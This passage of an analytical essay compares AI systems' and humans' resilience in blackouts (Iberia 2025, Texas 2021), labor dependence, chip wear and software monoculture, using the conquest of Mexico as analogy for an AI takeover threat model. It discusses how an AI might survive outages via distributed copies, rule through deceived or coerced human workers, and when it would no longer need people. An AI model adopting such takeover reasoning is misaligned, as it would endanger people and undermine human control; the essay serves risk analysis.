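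Electricity matters most because so much else runs on it, including water pumps, mobile phone masts and most heating systems. When the grid fails, a data center runs briefly on batteries until its diesel generators start. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the power grid, reports that the industry standard requires data centers to store enough fuel for 12 hours. Hospitals have similar equipment, but most homes have none.

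### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found several interacting causes. Voltage in southern Spain rose quickly, and generators began to disconnect. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and made others disconnect. The peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid within half a minute of the first large loss of generation. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

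Published figures for the length of the blackout range from about 10 to 23 hours, probably because they measure different things. Many people had power again by late evening. Digital Substation, an engineering news site, reports that the grid took 12 hours to restore in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The last Spanish customers got power back at 11:00 the next morning, more than 22 hours after the failure.

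Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout, seven of them in Spain. Half came from fumes or fires caused by improvised light, heat or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for less obvious deaths by comparing total deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They estimate that about 167 extra people died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women over 85 accounted for most of the increase. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

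*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate of 147 extra deaths in Spain, but its range included zero. The increase also disappears when Konstantinoudis and Riou count the whole week. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Mild weather probably kept the toll down.

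Companies lost money too. The oil company Repsol has spoken of seeking about €125 million for damage to its refinery business, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026), but nobody has yet established who should pay.

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) is an account from ESpanix, a Spanish exchange where internet networks connect to pass traffic. All but one of the main data centers ran without interruption during the blackout, as did hospitals, airports and the water supply. Mobile data lasted about two hours and phone calls about four. Small data centers shut down when their generators ran out of fuel, because filling stations had no power and fuel trucks were stuck in traffic. Staff at one small site in Madrid drained the fuel from their own cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the grid came back.

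Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four large exchanges fell 33 to 70 percent within minutes, but settled at normal night-time levels. The machines were mostly still working, but their users had gone offline. The German research center emergenCITY reports that business and gaming services nearly vanished, while traffic passing through the region held up well. An AI system in a Madrid data center could therefore have kept running and stayed connected to the rest of the world, but it would have lost contact with most people nearby.

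Backup power was less reliable at one large data center, where generators began to fail some hours into the blackout. Hohlfeld and his colleagues found that this partial failure disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout itself. Shreedhar and colleagues point out that a Spanish site with only the required 12 hours of fuel and no deliveries would have lost power four hours before the grid was restored.

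### The Texas outages of February 2021

The failure in Texas lasted longer and came in dangerous weather. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid standards (NERC), traces the failure to extreme cold, which froze power stations and the wells and processing plants that supplied many of them with natural gas. Freezing and fuel problems caused about three quarters of the generator failures.

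Early on 15 February, the operators of the state's main grid had nine minutes to prevent another large group of power stations from shutting down, which could have blacked out the whole system. They prevented this by cutting customers off, and they kept ordering cuts for nearly three days. Some customers had no power for up to four days. Local officials told more than 14 million people to boil their water. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion.

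FERC and NERC write that more than 4.5 million people lost power. Others often give the figure as 4.5 million homes and businesses, which would mean many more people. The larger count fits better with a University of Houston survey, which found that nearly 70 percent of those on the main grid lost power at some point, for 42 hours on average.

Svitek (2022) reports for the Texas Tribune that Texas's final count of deaths from Winter Storm Uri was 246, close to two thirds of them from hypothermia. When the official toll was 151, BuzzFeed News estimated that the true number was four or five times as high, or about 600 to 750. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes lost power or water, and that their residents died at a higher rate afterward than residents of other homes.

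Most data centers got through the outages. DCD (2021), a trade publication, found that every operator it spoke to had at least 48 hours of diesel on site. One building in Houston had 65,000 gallons, enough for seven to ten days. Digital Realty, a large operator, lost grid power for 6 to 14 hours at some sites. It had contracts for fuel deliveries within 24 hours, but local suppliers had no electricity to pump diesel into their trucks. The fuel came from other states over icy roads and arrived shortly before the deadline.

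These accounts may be too rosy, because operators that fared well are more likely to talk to a trade publication. In another article, DCD reports that Availity, a health-care company, lost its data center for 11 hours and that the city of Austin's data center also went down.

### Why the machines did better

In both blackouts, people were harmed more than data centers, because data centers had generators, fuel contracts and trained staff, and most households had none of these. The physical differences between human bodies and computers mattered little. An office computer in Houston stopped as soon as the power did, while hospital patients in Madrid were about as well protected as the servers.

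The other reason was that people decide who keeps electricity in a shortage. When the Texas city of Denton lost its gas supply, it cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. The Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin kept its power throughout because the authorities treated it as critical infrastructure. Its managers knew that hundreds of thousands of households had no electricity and chose to shut most of the center down.

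During another winter storm, in January 2026, the American energy secretary let grid operators tell data centers and other large users to switch to their own generators, leaving more grid power for everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) reports that some data centers also cut their consumption voluntarily. As long as people run the grid, they can put households first in a shortage. AI systems that controlled the grid could put data centers first, but gaining that control would already be much of a takeover.

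### What could shift the balance toward AI systems

On-site power would help most. According to Fortune (2026), the energy secretary said that backup generators at data centers and other large American businesses could produce 35 gigawatts, enough for many millions of homes. But these generators run on diesel, which someone has to deliver.

The fuel problem is much worse for AI than for ordinary computing. The supercomputer center in Austin normally uses about 6 megawatts, while the largest AI data centers are reaching about a gigawatt, more than 150 times as much. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour. At that rate, the 65,000 gallons that could run the Houston building for at least a week would run a gigawatt site for less than an hour. Running the site for the standard 12 hours would take over 800,000 gallons.

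Some companies have therefore built power plants next to their data centers, though usually to get electricity sooner than the grid could provide it, as the AI company xAI did when it installed gas turbines at its Memphis site in 2024. Such a site can keep running when the grid fails, but it still depends on a gas pipeline. At the worst point of the 2021 storm, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen by more than half, partly because gas facilities had lost electricity. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel, but a site drawing a gigawatt day and night would need about 100 square kilometers of panels.

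Spreading an AI system over several countries protects it better than backup fuel does. The Iberian blackout barely crossed the French border, so a copy of the same model in Frankfurt would have been unaffected. During the Texas storm, the internet company Akamai learned that a data center hosting its applications was running low on fuel, and began planning to move them elsewhere. Software can be moved to another continent in a few minutes, which isn't possible for a family in an unheated house.

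Humanity is even more spread out, though. Spain and Portugal contain less than 1 percent of the world's people. Advanced AI chips are concentrated in far fewer places, so losing one region could remove a larger share of AI systems' computing power than of the human population. Copies may also share a software flaw, like the one in the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

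### Pausing and dying

People can freeze to death in a blackout, whereas an AI model can be restarted when the power returns. A trained model is a file of numbers. With a trillion numbers at two bytes each, the file takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the model's computers lose power, it stops and any unsaved work is lost. It has the same abilities when someone loads the file onto suitable machines again, whether that happens an hour or a year later.

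The Austin supercomputer shows how easily a computer can be paused. Its staff turned machines off as they became idle, brought its power use below 1 megawatt and kept it there from Monday to Friday. But they left one pump running so that the water in the cooling pipes wouldn't freeze, and pipes did burst in another university building across the street. Stored files also decay. Hard drives can become unreadable after some years on a shelf, though good magnetic tape lasts for decades.

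In a contest for power, an AI system must be able to act as well as survive, and a paused system can't act. Smallpox helped the Spaniards because they could still act while their opponents were ill. A blackout that stopped an AI system but left people cold and able to act would give people the advantage. They could use the time to examine the system, change it or decide not to turn it back on. Being able to pause protects an AI system from permanent loss, but it helps in a takeover only if other copies are still running or someone is willing to restart it.

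### Brief, regional and global failures

People suffer more than AI systems in an outage that ends before the generators run out of fuel, but the difference is far too small to matter in a takeover. The blackout in Spain caused an estimated three or four deaths per million people, while smallpox killed at least 200,000 per million in central Mexico. A short blackout disrupts coordination more than it reduces the population. ESpanix had a satellite phone for emergencies, but Beck Peccoz calls it completely useless because every other phone was off. Even so, the Spanish and Portuguese governments kept functioning, and the problem was over in a day.

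AI systems would fare best compared with people in a regional failure that lasts for days or weeks. The Texas death toll, between 8 and 26 per million depending on the estimate, shows how quickly the harm to people grows in bad weather. Local data centers also stop once deliveries fail, so an AI system confined to the region would be unable to act while most people there still could, but one with copies elsewhere would lose only some of its computing power.

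The 2024 floods in southern Brazil, which lasted about a month and killed more than 180 people, are a partial test of this question. *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications (2025)* found that the floods affected many data centers and internet providers, and that the internet exchange in Porto Alegre lost traffic for a week. But the first storm cut the number of networks reachable through the exchange by only about 10 percent, and the number then recovered. People in a region hit like this are worse off than an AI system with copies in many places. However, people outside the region are also unharmed, and they can send help or, if there is an attacker, fight it. Whether an attacker could exploit the disruption is a different question from which side it hurts more.

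If electricity failed everywhere and stayed off for months, far more people would die than in any blackout so far, because cities could not get enough water or food. But AI systems would probably lose more of their ability to act than people would. Nearly all data centers would run out of generator fuel within days or weeks. People with access to land and water could live without electricity, though in much smaller numbers than today. Models would remain stored on disks but could not run until somebody rebuilt enough industry, which the survivors would have little reason to prioritize.

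AI systems with their own sources of power would last longer, until their hardware wore out. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips. Even if each interruption had ruined a chip, only about 6 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would still work after 11 years. Wear would shorten that time, and pumps, batteries and transformers might fail sooner. To outlast people in a permanent global failure, AI systems would need power plants, chip factories, and robots that could maintain all of this equipment without human help. No existing AI system has anything close to the robot economy described in *AI 2027*.

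## Dependence on the labor of the conquered

The Spaniards in Mexico lived on native labor and tribute, so epidemics that killed their subjects deprived them of workers and taxpayers. AI systems have a similar weakness for now, because people make their chips and keep the power stations running. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576 are good evidence of how such a loss affects a ruler. Neither played any part in the conquest, because the Spaniards had already governed central Mexico for more than twenty years by 1545.

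### Central Mexico after 1545 and 1576

The Nahua called both diseases *cocoliztli*. The friar Bernardino de Sahagún wrote that he had buried more than 10,000 people at Tlatelolco in the first epidemic before he fell ill himself. In November 1576, while the second was still spreading, he feared that no natives would be left if it went on for another three or four months. McCaa, in *¿Fue el siglo XVI una catástrofe demográfica para México?*, also reports that Sahagún expected the land would then go back to forest and wild animals, because there were too few Spaniards to settle it.

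The Spaniards mostly escaped. According to *Discover*, the Mexican epidemiologist Rodolfo Acuña-Soto thinks cocoliztli was a native hemorrhagic fever that rodents spread when the rains returned after years of drought. He argues that the natives suffered most because they were hungry, lived in poor conditions and worked in the fields. In 2018, however, geneticists reported finding the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* in people who had died in the 1545 epidemic, so the cause is still uncertain. If Acuña-Soto is right about why the Spaniards escaped, their position as rulers protected them, and childhood infections had little to do with it.

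Virginia Tech's table of epidemics puts the death rate at 80 percent in 1545 and 45 percent in 1576. A friar wrote that the viceroy's inquiry after the second epidemic found more than two million dead. If that was 45 percent of the population, about 4.4 million people were alive when the epidemic began. That is nearly as many as the lowest estimates for 1519, before any of the epidemics, so these figures can't all be right.

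Historians' totals for the century differ just as much. McCaa collected these estimates for central Mexico, and the percentage declines are calculated from them.

| Scholar | Fall | Millions of people in 1519 | Millions of people in 1595 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Borah | 92–95% | 18–30 | 1.4 |
| Zambardino | 66–89% | 5–10 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Cook and Simpson | 71–80% | 10.5 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Mendizábal | 71% | 8.2 | 2.4 |
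| Aguirre Beltrán | 56% | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Rosenblat | 22% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Only Rosenblat puts the fall below a quarter, and McCaa found that he had cited no source for Mexico from before 1570. The highest estimates also have problems. Cook and Borah worked backward from tribute, by valuing the goods each town paid and estimating how much each taxpayer owed. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023), in *Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI*, point out that this method implies people in one town paid 31 times as much per head as people in another. Tribute is a poor guide to population because early colonial tribute largely followed the Aztec system, in which a province's payment depended more on what it produced and how hard it had resisted conquest than on how many people lived there.

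George Kubler, a historian of architecture, used tribute records only to follow the population trend. He found that the population fell by about 60 percent between 1520 and 1595, dropping steeply during the three great epidemics and partly recovering after the first two. The true loss was probably between half and nine tenths.

### From encomienda to labor drafts

In the first decades, the Spaniards drew on this population through the encomienda, a royal grant that gave a colonist the labor and tribute of particular native towns. Few Spaniards were needed to run it because they took over an Aztec arrangement, which had usually left local rulers in place and made them deliver tribute at fixed intervals. The towns of Amatepeque and Almoloya, for instance, had to supply twenty mine workers, and sixty loads of maize every twenty days.

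Deaths did not automatically lower these demands. *This Day in Labor History* (2026) recounts that the Spaniards kept the encomienda at the same rate after 1576, and that native people regarded this as a tax on the dead. If 45 percent of a town's taxpayers died and the town owed as much as before, each survivor would have to pay about 1.8 times as much. *Los límites del impuesto justo* describes disputes in native towns over unjust collection after epidemics and failed harvests. Heavier demands could reduce the population further. *Demographic catastrophe and its causes* quotes the royal judge Alonso de Zorita, who wrote in about 1565 that taxes and mistreatment had contributed as much as illness to the decline.

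The survivors could pay only so much tribute. According to its historian Pomar, Texcoco once had some 15,000 householders, but fewer than 600 remained by the 1580s. Some of the missing had probably moved away, since Kubler noted that people left for mines, estates and cities partly to escape tribute. But a colonist with rights to a town's tribute lost income whether its people died or left.

The textbook chapter *Population and Labor* dates the Spaniards' introduction of rationed labor drafts in central Mexico to the 1550s. Each town had to send a small share of its men for about a week at a time, and an official assigned them to farms, mines or building works for a low wage. Under the earlier encomienda system, a colonist could keep his workers to himself. The draft spread a shrinking workforce among more employers, including newer colonists who had no encomienda.

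Scarce labor was only one reason for the change. The New Laws of 1542, which threatened the encomienda and ordered an end to native slavery, came three years before the epidemic. Knowt's *AP World 192*, a set of study notes, gives the usual political explanation, that the crown did not want the conquerors to become a new nobility. The Spaniards probably rationed labor because of the epidemics, but the crown took control of it from the colonists in large part for political reasons.

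The Spaniards' colony stayed profitable after they lost most of their subjects. Kubler wrote that its profits peaked toward the end of the century, when the native population was near its lowest. The main reason was silver, which colonists had found in large amounts at Zacatecas in 1546, and which took thousands of miners rather than hundreds of thousands. Sheep and cattle also spread over land that farmers had left, and herding takes little labor. So the Spaniards still depended on native workers, but they could change to businesses that needed fewer of them.

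### How far labor shortage drove the slave trade

The crown authorized the import of enslaved Africans in 1518, a year before Cortés landed, so deaths in central Mexico did not start the trade. The collapse of the native population in the Caribbean had probably already increased demand for them. After 1545, deaths in Mexico increased it further. The history site Brewminate writes that labor drafts collapsed after the epidemics and that the shortage of workers encouraged the growth of African slavery.

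Africans probably replaced only a small part of the lost labor. Historians usually estimate that traders brought somewhat over 100,000 Africans to Mexico before 1640. Zambardino estimates that central Mexico lost between 3.3 million and 8.9 million people in the sixteenth century. By these estimates, the Africans would have made up for between 1 and 3 percent of the loss.

Other causes determined who the new workers were and how many came. The crown had restricted the enslavement of natives but not of Africans. Portuguese merchants already ran a slave trade from the African coast, and between 1580 and 1640 Spain and Portugal had the same king, which made it easier for the merchants to sell in Spanish ports. Mexican silver paid for the people they sold. When Portugal broke away in 1640, the trade to Mexico shrank sharply, although the native population was still near its lowest. The labor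 shortage explains part of the demand, but supply and law seem to have mattered at least as much.

### The people an AI system needs

People mine and refine the copper, quartz and rarer minerals that go into computers and power lines. A few factories, mostly in East Asia, make the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML can build. ASML, a Dutch company, has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, employs over 80,000 people. Other workers package the chips with memory, install them in servers, run the power plants, and repair power lines after storms.

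Software now does part of the maintenance. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a failure interrupts training every 18 minutes when it runs on that many GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Their system lets the healthy groups of machines continue while a failed group restarts. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

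When a server breaks, the software stops using it and moves the work elsewhere, but somebody still has to replace the broken part. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair times on a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that serviced it.

An epidemic could disrupt this workforce more than it disrupted the one in Mexico. Most Mexican adults could farm, so if a quarter of the farmers died, the others could do about three quarters of the work. Making chips takes specialists. Suppose, for illustration, that one step in a factory needs ten people whom nobody else can replace, and each has a 75 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all ten survive is 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. This is too pessimistic, because real companies have deputies and manuals and an AI system might train new staff quickly, but it shows how an epidemic could stop production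 even if most workers survived.

### How far robots could take over

Robots do best where they can repeat the same movements in the same place. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, and most do this kind of work. A commenter discussing *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a factory that often ran for six hours or more without anyone touching it, although some of its machines needed frequent attention.

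Humanoid robots, which can in principle do a wider range of jobs, have a short record. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its machines had run for about 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. The robots did only this one task, and a full-time human employee works more hours than that in a year.

Data-center operators seem to publish little about robots that repair servers. Robots have fetched and loaded storage tapes for decades, a task that is easy to automate because every cartridge is the same. Replacing a faulty chip is harder because it can mean pulling out a server that weighs over 100 kilograms and disconnecting cables or coolant pipes, often without knowing in advance which part has failed.

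The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes it as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing without any human labor. Such systems, she says, could keep going if a plague killed everyone. In January 2026, she wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that this was plausible within five to ten years.

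Her forecast relies on robotics advancing much faster than it has so far. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, roughly half as many as the AI systems in *AI 2027* eventually build in a month. AI systems better at engineering than people might close the gap quickly. But none of the robots described here could run a power station or a chip factory without people, so an AI system that lost its human workers in 2026 would have nothing to replace them with.

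### How fast the chips would wear out

Suppose that nobody repaired or replaced any chips, but that electricity and cooling somehow continued. If a share *r* of the working chips fails each year, the share left after *t* years is

Share left = (1 − r)^t

Meta's Llama 3 run gives a first estimate of *r*. The run used 16,384 chips and had 148 processor faults in 54 days. If every fault destroyed a chip for good, the loss would be about 6 percent a year. Adding the 72 memory faults usually quoted with them makes 220 faults, or about 9 percent a year. Meta's published percentages don't quite match these counts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that processor and memory faults caused 30.1 and 17.2 percent of 419 interruptions, which comes to 198 faults, or about 8 percent a year.

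Salpekar and colleagues have newer data from a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. If each server held eight chips, their interruption rate implies a run of about 74 days. The 155 memory faults and 50 processor faults in that time amount to about 3 percent of the chips per year. Meta attributes part of the improvement to aggressively removing unreliable chips, which it could do only because it had replacements.

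The highest rates come from IBM, whose hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these failures required repair by the supplier. IBM's figures may include parts other than chips, but chips can't be used while the server that holds them is down.

| Failure rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (newer Meta job) | 86% | 74% |
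| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 62% | 39% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 5% | 0.2% |

Treating every fault as permanent is probably too pessimistic. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures. In another study, on 256 chips, restarts could fix 73 percent of failures. The same few chips also tend to fail repeatedly. When *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) excluded the chips with the most errors, the average time between errors rose from 67 to 190 hours of running time per server. A count of faults is therefore higher than the number of chips that have broken.

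In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Sean Goedecke traces the popular claim that AI GPUs last at most three years to an anonymous source quoted in a tweet. He counters with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. Both companies sell computing, so they have a reason to make their hardware sound durable.

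Assuming a constant failure rate may still underestimate failures over ten years, because the Meta figures cover only a few weeks and chips can fail more often as they age. The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues analyzed 19,319 of its older chips in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) and found that 4,220 of them, or 22 percent, failed, many at around three and a half years. Goedecke notes that over 90 percent of chips in some of the coolest spots survived for six years, compared with closer to 60 percent in warmer ones. Newer chips draw more power, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s.

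Even a badly worn cluster could run AI models. A two-terabyte model would need about 32 chips of the kind Meta used, including some spare memory for computation. If chips failed at the Llama 3 rate, about 6,400 of the 16,384 would remain after ten years, enough to run 200 copies of the model. At IBM's highest rate, about 35 would remain, enough for one copy. Pumps, switches and power supplies would probably fail before the chips, and electricity would fail long before any of them. An AI system that suddenly lost all its human workers would need to replace those at the power station within days, but it might have years to learn how to make chips.

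### Whether needing workers would protect people

One view is that an AI system that depends on human labor would defeat itself by killing people, because it would lose its supply of power and hardware. The state of robotics in 2026 supports this view, since robots can't yet replace the workers who provide both. An AI system that understood its situation and wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to release a pathogen, and a natural pandemic as severe as the one in Mexico would harm it.

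The Spaniards' need for workers did not stop them from working people to death. In the Caribbean, the native population collapsed even though colonists depended on its labor. This happened partly because each colonist gained from pushing his own workers hard, while the shrinking population hurt everyone. Several competing AI systems could have the same problem, though a single system that planned decades ahead probably would not.

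Some evidence suggests that the Spaniards also tried to keep people alive. Diego Muñoz Camargo, the Tlaxcalan historian, thought that many had survived the 1576 epidemic because Spaniards and clergy gave them remedies. The motive may have been charity, self-interest or both. The Spaniards did not choose the epidemics and could not stop them, so Mexico doesn't show whether a ruler would deliberately kill workers it needed.

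A second view is that dependence only delays the danger until automation is good enough. Both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable assume something like this. The logic is sound, since an AI system that spares people only because it needs their work has no reason to spare them once robots can do that work. The evidence on chip wear suggests that an AI system could stop needing people before it is fully self-sufficient. With a data center, a power plant and enough capable robots to maintain them, it might run on existing chips and scavenged parts while it built the rest of what it needed. The length of the delay depends mostly on robotics, and Cotra's estimate of five to ten years rests on judgment rather than measurement.

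An AI system that could run the whole economy would not need human labor, so it would have one less reason to keep people alive. Automation would not in itself give the system a reason to kill them, though. The system might no longer need to kill anyone to get what it wanted, because people would by then depend on machines for food and power, which would give it control over them.

The third possibility is that an AI system would rule through human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which examines how AI could speed up physical production, gives some reason to take this seriously. It forecasts a period in which AI systems direct human labor because they plan better than people but don't yet have enough robots, followed by fully autonomous factories once human workers can't be made any more efficient. This forecast is about economics rather than takeover, but the arrangement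 would suit an AI system that wanted power. It could use existing companies and payrolls, much as the Spaniards used the Aztec tribute system.

Ruling this way would require the workers to cooperate. In Mexico, people moved away to avoid tribute, and the labor drafts depended on officials who could compel towns to send men. An AI system would have to pay its workers, deceive them, or get other people to coerce them. Its workers could also do more damage than Mexican farmers, because a few people at a power station can shut down a data center in minutes. But they would have to know they were working for an AI, and enough of them would have to refuse at the same time.

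A pandemic would strengthen the survivors' bargaining position by making them harder to replace. After the Black Death, English workers could demand much higher wages, and Parliament passed laws to keep pay down. If a disease killed a quarter of the world's power-plant operators and chip engineers before robots could do their jobs, an AI system would need the remaining ones even more.

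## Software monoculture compared with immunological homogeneity

In 1992 Francis Black, an epidemiologist at Yale, proposed that Native Americans had died in such numbers partly because their immune genes were unusually alike. Security researchers later made a similar argument about software monoculture, meaning wide reliance on the same software, which lets one flaw affect many machines at once. If people's defenses against a takeover are more uniform than the attacker's, that difference could be an analogue of the unequal vulnerability to epidemics in colonial conquest. But AI systems are also software, and two copies of a model are more alike than any two people.

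### Black's hypothesis

Half of the Xikrin of the Brazilian Amazon died in 1962 and 1963, when they tried to set up trade with the wider society. Of the 800 Surui alive at first contact in 1980, 600 were dead six years later. Black (1994), in *An Explanation of High Death Rates Among New World Peoples*, begins with these cases and attributes such losses to many different diseases. He accepts that the invaders' cruelty contributed, but considers it not clearly worse than what Africans brought to the Americas had suffered, so he asks why disease killed so many of these peoples.

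He had gone to the Amazon in the 1960s to study how isolated peoples reacted to the measles vaccine, according to *An Unusual and Fast Disappearing Opportunity*, a history of the fieldwork. Their immune systems responded normally, so he looked instead at how similar their immune genes were to one another.

The relevant genes are called HLA in humans and MHC in animals generally. They encode molecules that display fragments of a cell's contents, so that immune cells can recognize and kill infected cells. Each version of the genes displays some fragments better than others. A virus makes copying errors as it multiplies, and the variants that the infected person's molecules display badly survive best. Most of this adaptation is useless if the virus then infects someone with different HLA types, but if the next person has the same types, the virus is already partly adapted to them and can do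 more harm.

Black calculated that a virus passing between two native South Americans had about a one-in-three chance of meeting no new HLA type, compared with about one in 200 for a virus passing between two Africans. On this account, the weakness appears only when an infection passes through several similar people, and no individual has bad genes.

### Evidence and doubts

Laboratory experiments support the mechanism. When researchers pass a pathogen repeatedly through one type of host, it generally becomes more harmful to that type and less harmful to others, according to *Deep Sequencing of MHC-Adapted Viral Lines Reveals Complex Recombinational Exchanges*.

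Diversity seems to protect populations across species, but not by a reliable amount. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies and found a protective effect that varied considerably between settings. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (2026) covers 48 studies, mainly of animals, and puts the average effect at 0.29 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.02 (almost nothing) to 0.57 (a moderate benefit). For a conquest, the size of the epidemic matters most, and *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* notes that Gibson and Nguyen's result for epidemic size was not statistically significant.

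Measles provides some evidence from humans. Children who catch it at home may become sicker than those who catch it elsewhere. Black's hypothesis would predict this because relatives share HLA types, but *Measles Still Has a Devastating Impact in Unvaccinated Populations* suggests the simpler explanation that a child living with a patient takes in a larger dose of the virus.

Indigenous Americans may also have been less immunologically uniform before contact than they are today. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, report that their HLA diversity is now especially low, but that nobody has measured how low it was before contact. The population collapse may have caused part of it. The estimates they review include declines of 94 percent among the Mixe of Mexico and 96 percent among the Huilliche-Pehuenche of southern Chile,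 and any population that shrinks that much loses rare gene variants. Collen and colleagues also think that the Surui's low diversity probably did not impair their response to disease, which counts against Black's argument because the Surui are one of his examples.

Passing through varied hosts doesn't always weaken a virus, either. Seki, Nomura and colleagues found that an AIDS virus became more virulent after passing through animals with different MHC types (*In vivo virulence of MHC-adapted AIDS virus serially-passaged through MHC-mismatched hosts*, 2017).

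The hypothesis fits smallpox worse than measles. Measles is an RNA virus and mutates quickly, while smallpox has a large DNA genome that mutates slowly. Geneticists estimate that only one or two of its roughly 186,000 letters changed each year. Smallpox took about seven months to move from the Mexican coast through Tenochtitlan in 1520, so it had little time to adapt to the people it infected. Iceland's epidemic of 1707 also showed that smallpox could devastate Europeans.

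Even for measles, genetic uniformity leaves a lot unexplained. In 1911 the disease killed about 7 percent of the people in one district of Rotuma, a small Pacific island, and 22 percent in another, although genetic diversity was presumably about the same in both.

Another possible genetic explanation, which doesn't involve uniformity, is that immune genes suited to local diseases did little against new ones. *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* compares DNA from people who lived on the northwest coast of North America before and after European contact. Natural selection seems to have favored certain versions of one HLA gene before contact, and those versions became much rarer afterward. But the same study found no sign of this selection in modern people from the region, and Collen and colleagues warn that chance could also have caused the change.

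*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* finds little consensus on why so many people died. Waizbort and Porto, who are sympathetic to genetic explanations, say the case for inherited vulnerability needs more work, and Jones considers Black's idea plausible but speculative. Immunological homogeneity may well have made some later epidemics worse, but the lack of acquired immunity explains the outbreak of 1520 well enough without it.

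### The argument over Microsoft

In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Microsoft's Windows then ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. Geer and his colleagues argued that these computers all had the same flaws, so a program that exploited one flaw could spread across most of the world. They also thought Microsoft made the problem worse by tying its products tightly together, which added complexity and made it hard for customers to leave. They wanted governments to treat the dominance of one supplier as a security problem.

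Worms are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Two of them, Slammer in January 2003 and Blaster in August, caused widespread disruption. Both attacked only Microsoft software, which made them good examples of the risk of software monoculture.

The report was controversial partly because its publisher was a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases. Within days, Geer lost his job at a security company that had Microsoft as a client.

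A software monoculture is more dangerous than the uniformity Black described. In his account, a virus has to adapt to its first hosts before it can do extra harm to the next, and most people can still fight it. A software flaw is there from the start, and an attack that gives complete control of one machine will usually do the same on an identical one. Potato blight in Ireland in the 1840s is a closer comparison. Many of the poor grew a single variety, the Lumper, from pieces of earlier potatoes, so the plants were genetically identical and the blight destroyed whole fields.

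One of critics' three main objections to the monoculture argument was cost. An organization that runs two operating systems has to train staff, test programs and install updates for both, and may maintain both badly.

Another objection to diversity was that every extra system brings its own flaws, and an intruder may need only one way into a network. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If every machine runs the same system, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are exposed. With five unrelated systems in equal use, the chance that at least one has a flaw rises to 41 percent, but the chance that all five do falls to one in 100,000. The average share of machines exposed is 10 percent either way. Diversity therefore replaces a few total failures with more frequent partial ones. This is better for a society that mainly fears losing everything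 at once, though it may be worse for a bank that loses money in every break-in.

The last objection is the most serious, because the figure of one in 100,000 assumes that the systems fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because different people found the same parts of the problem hard.

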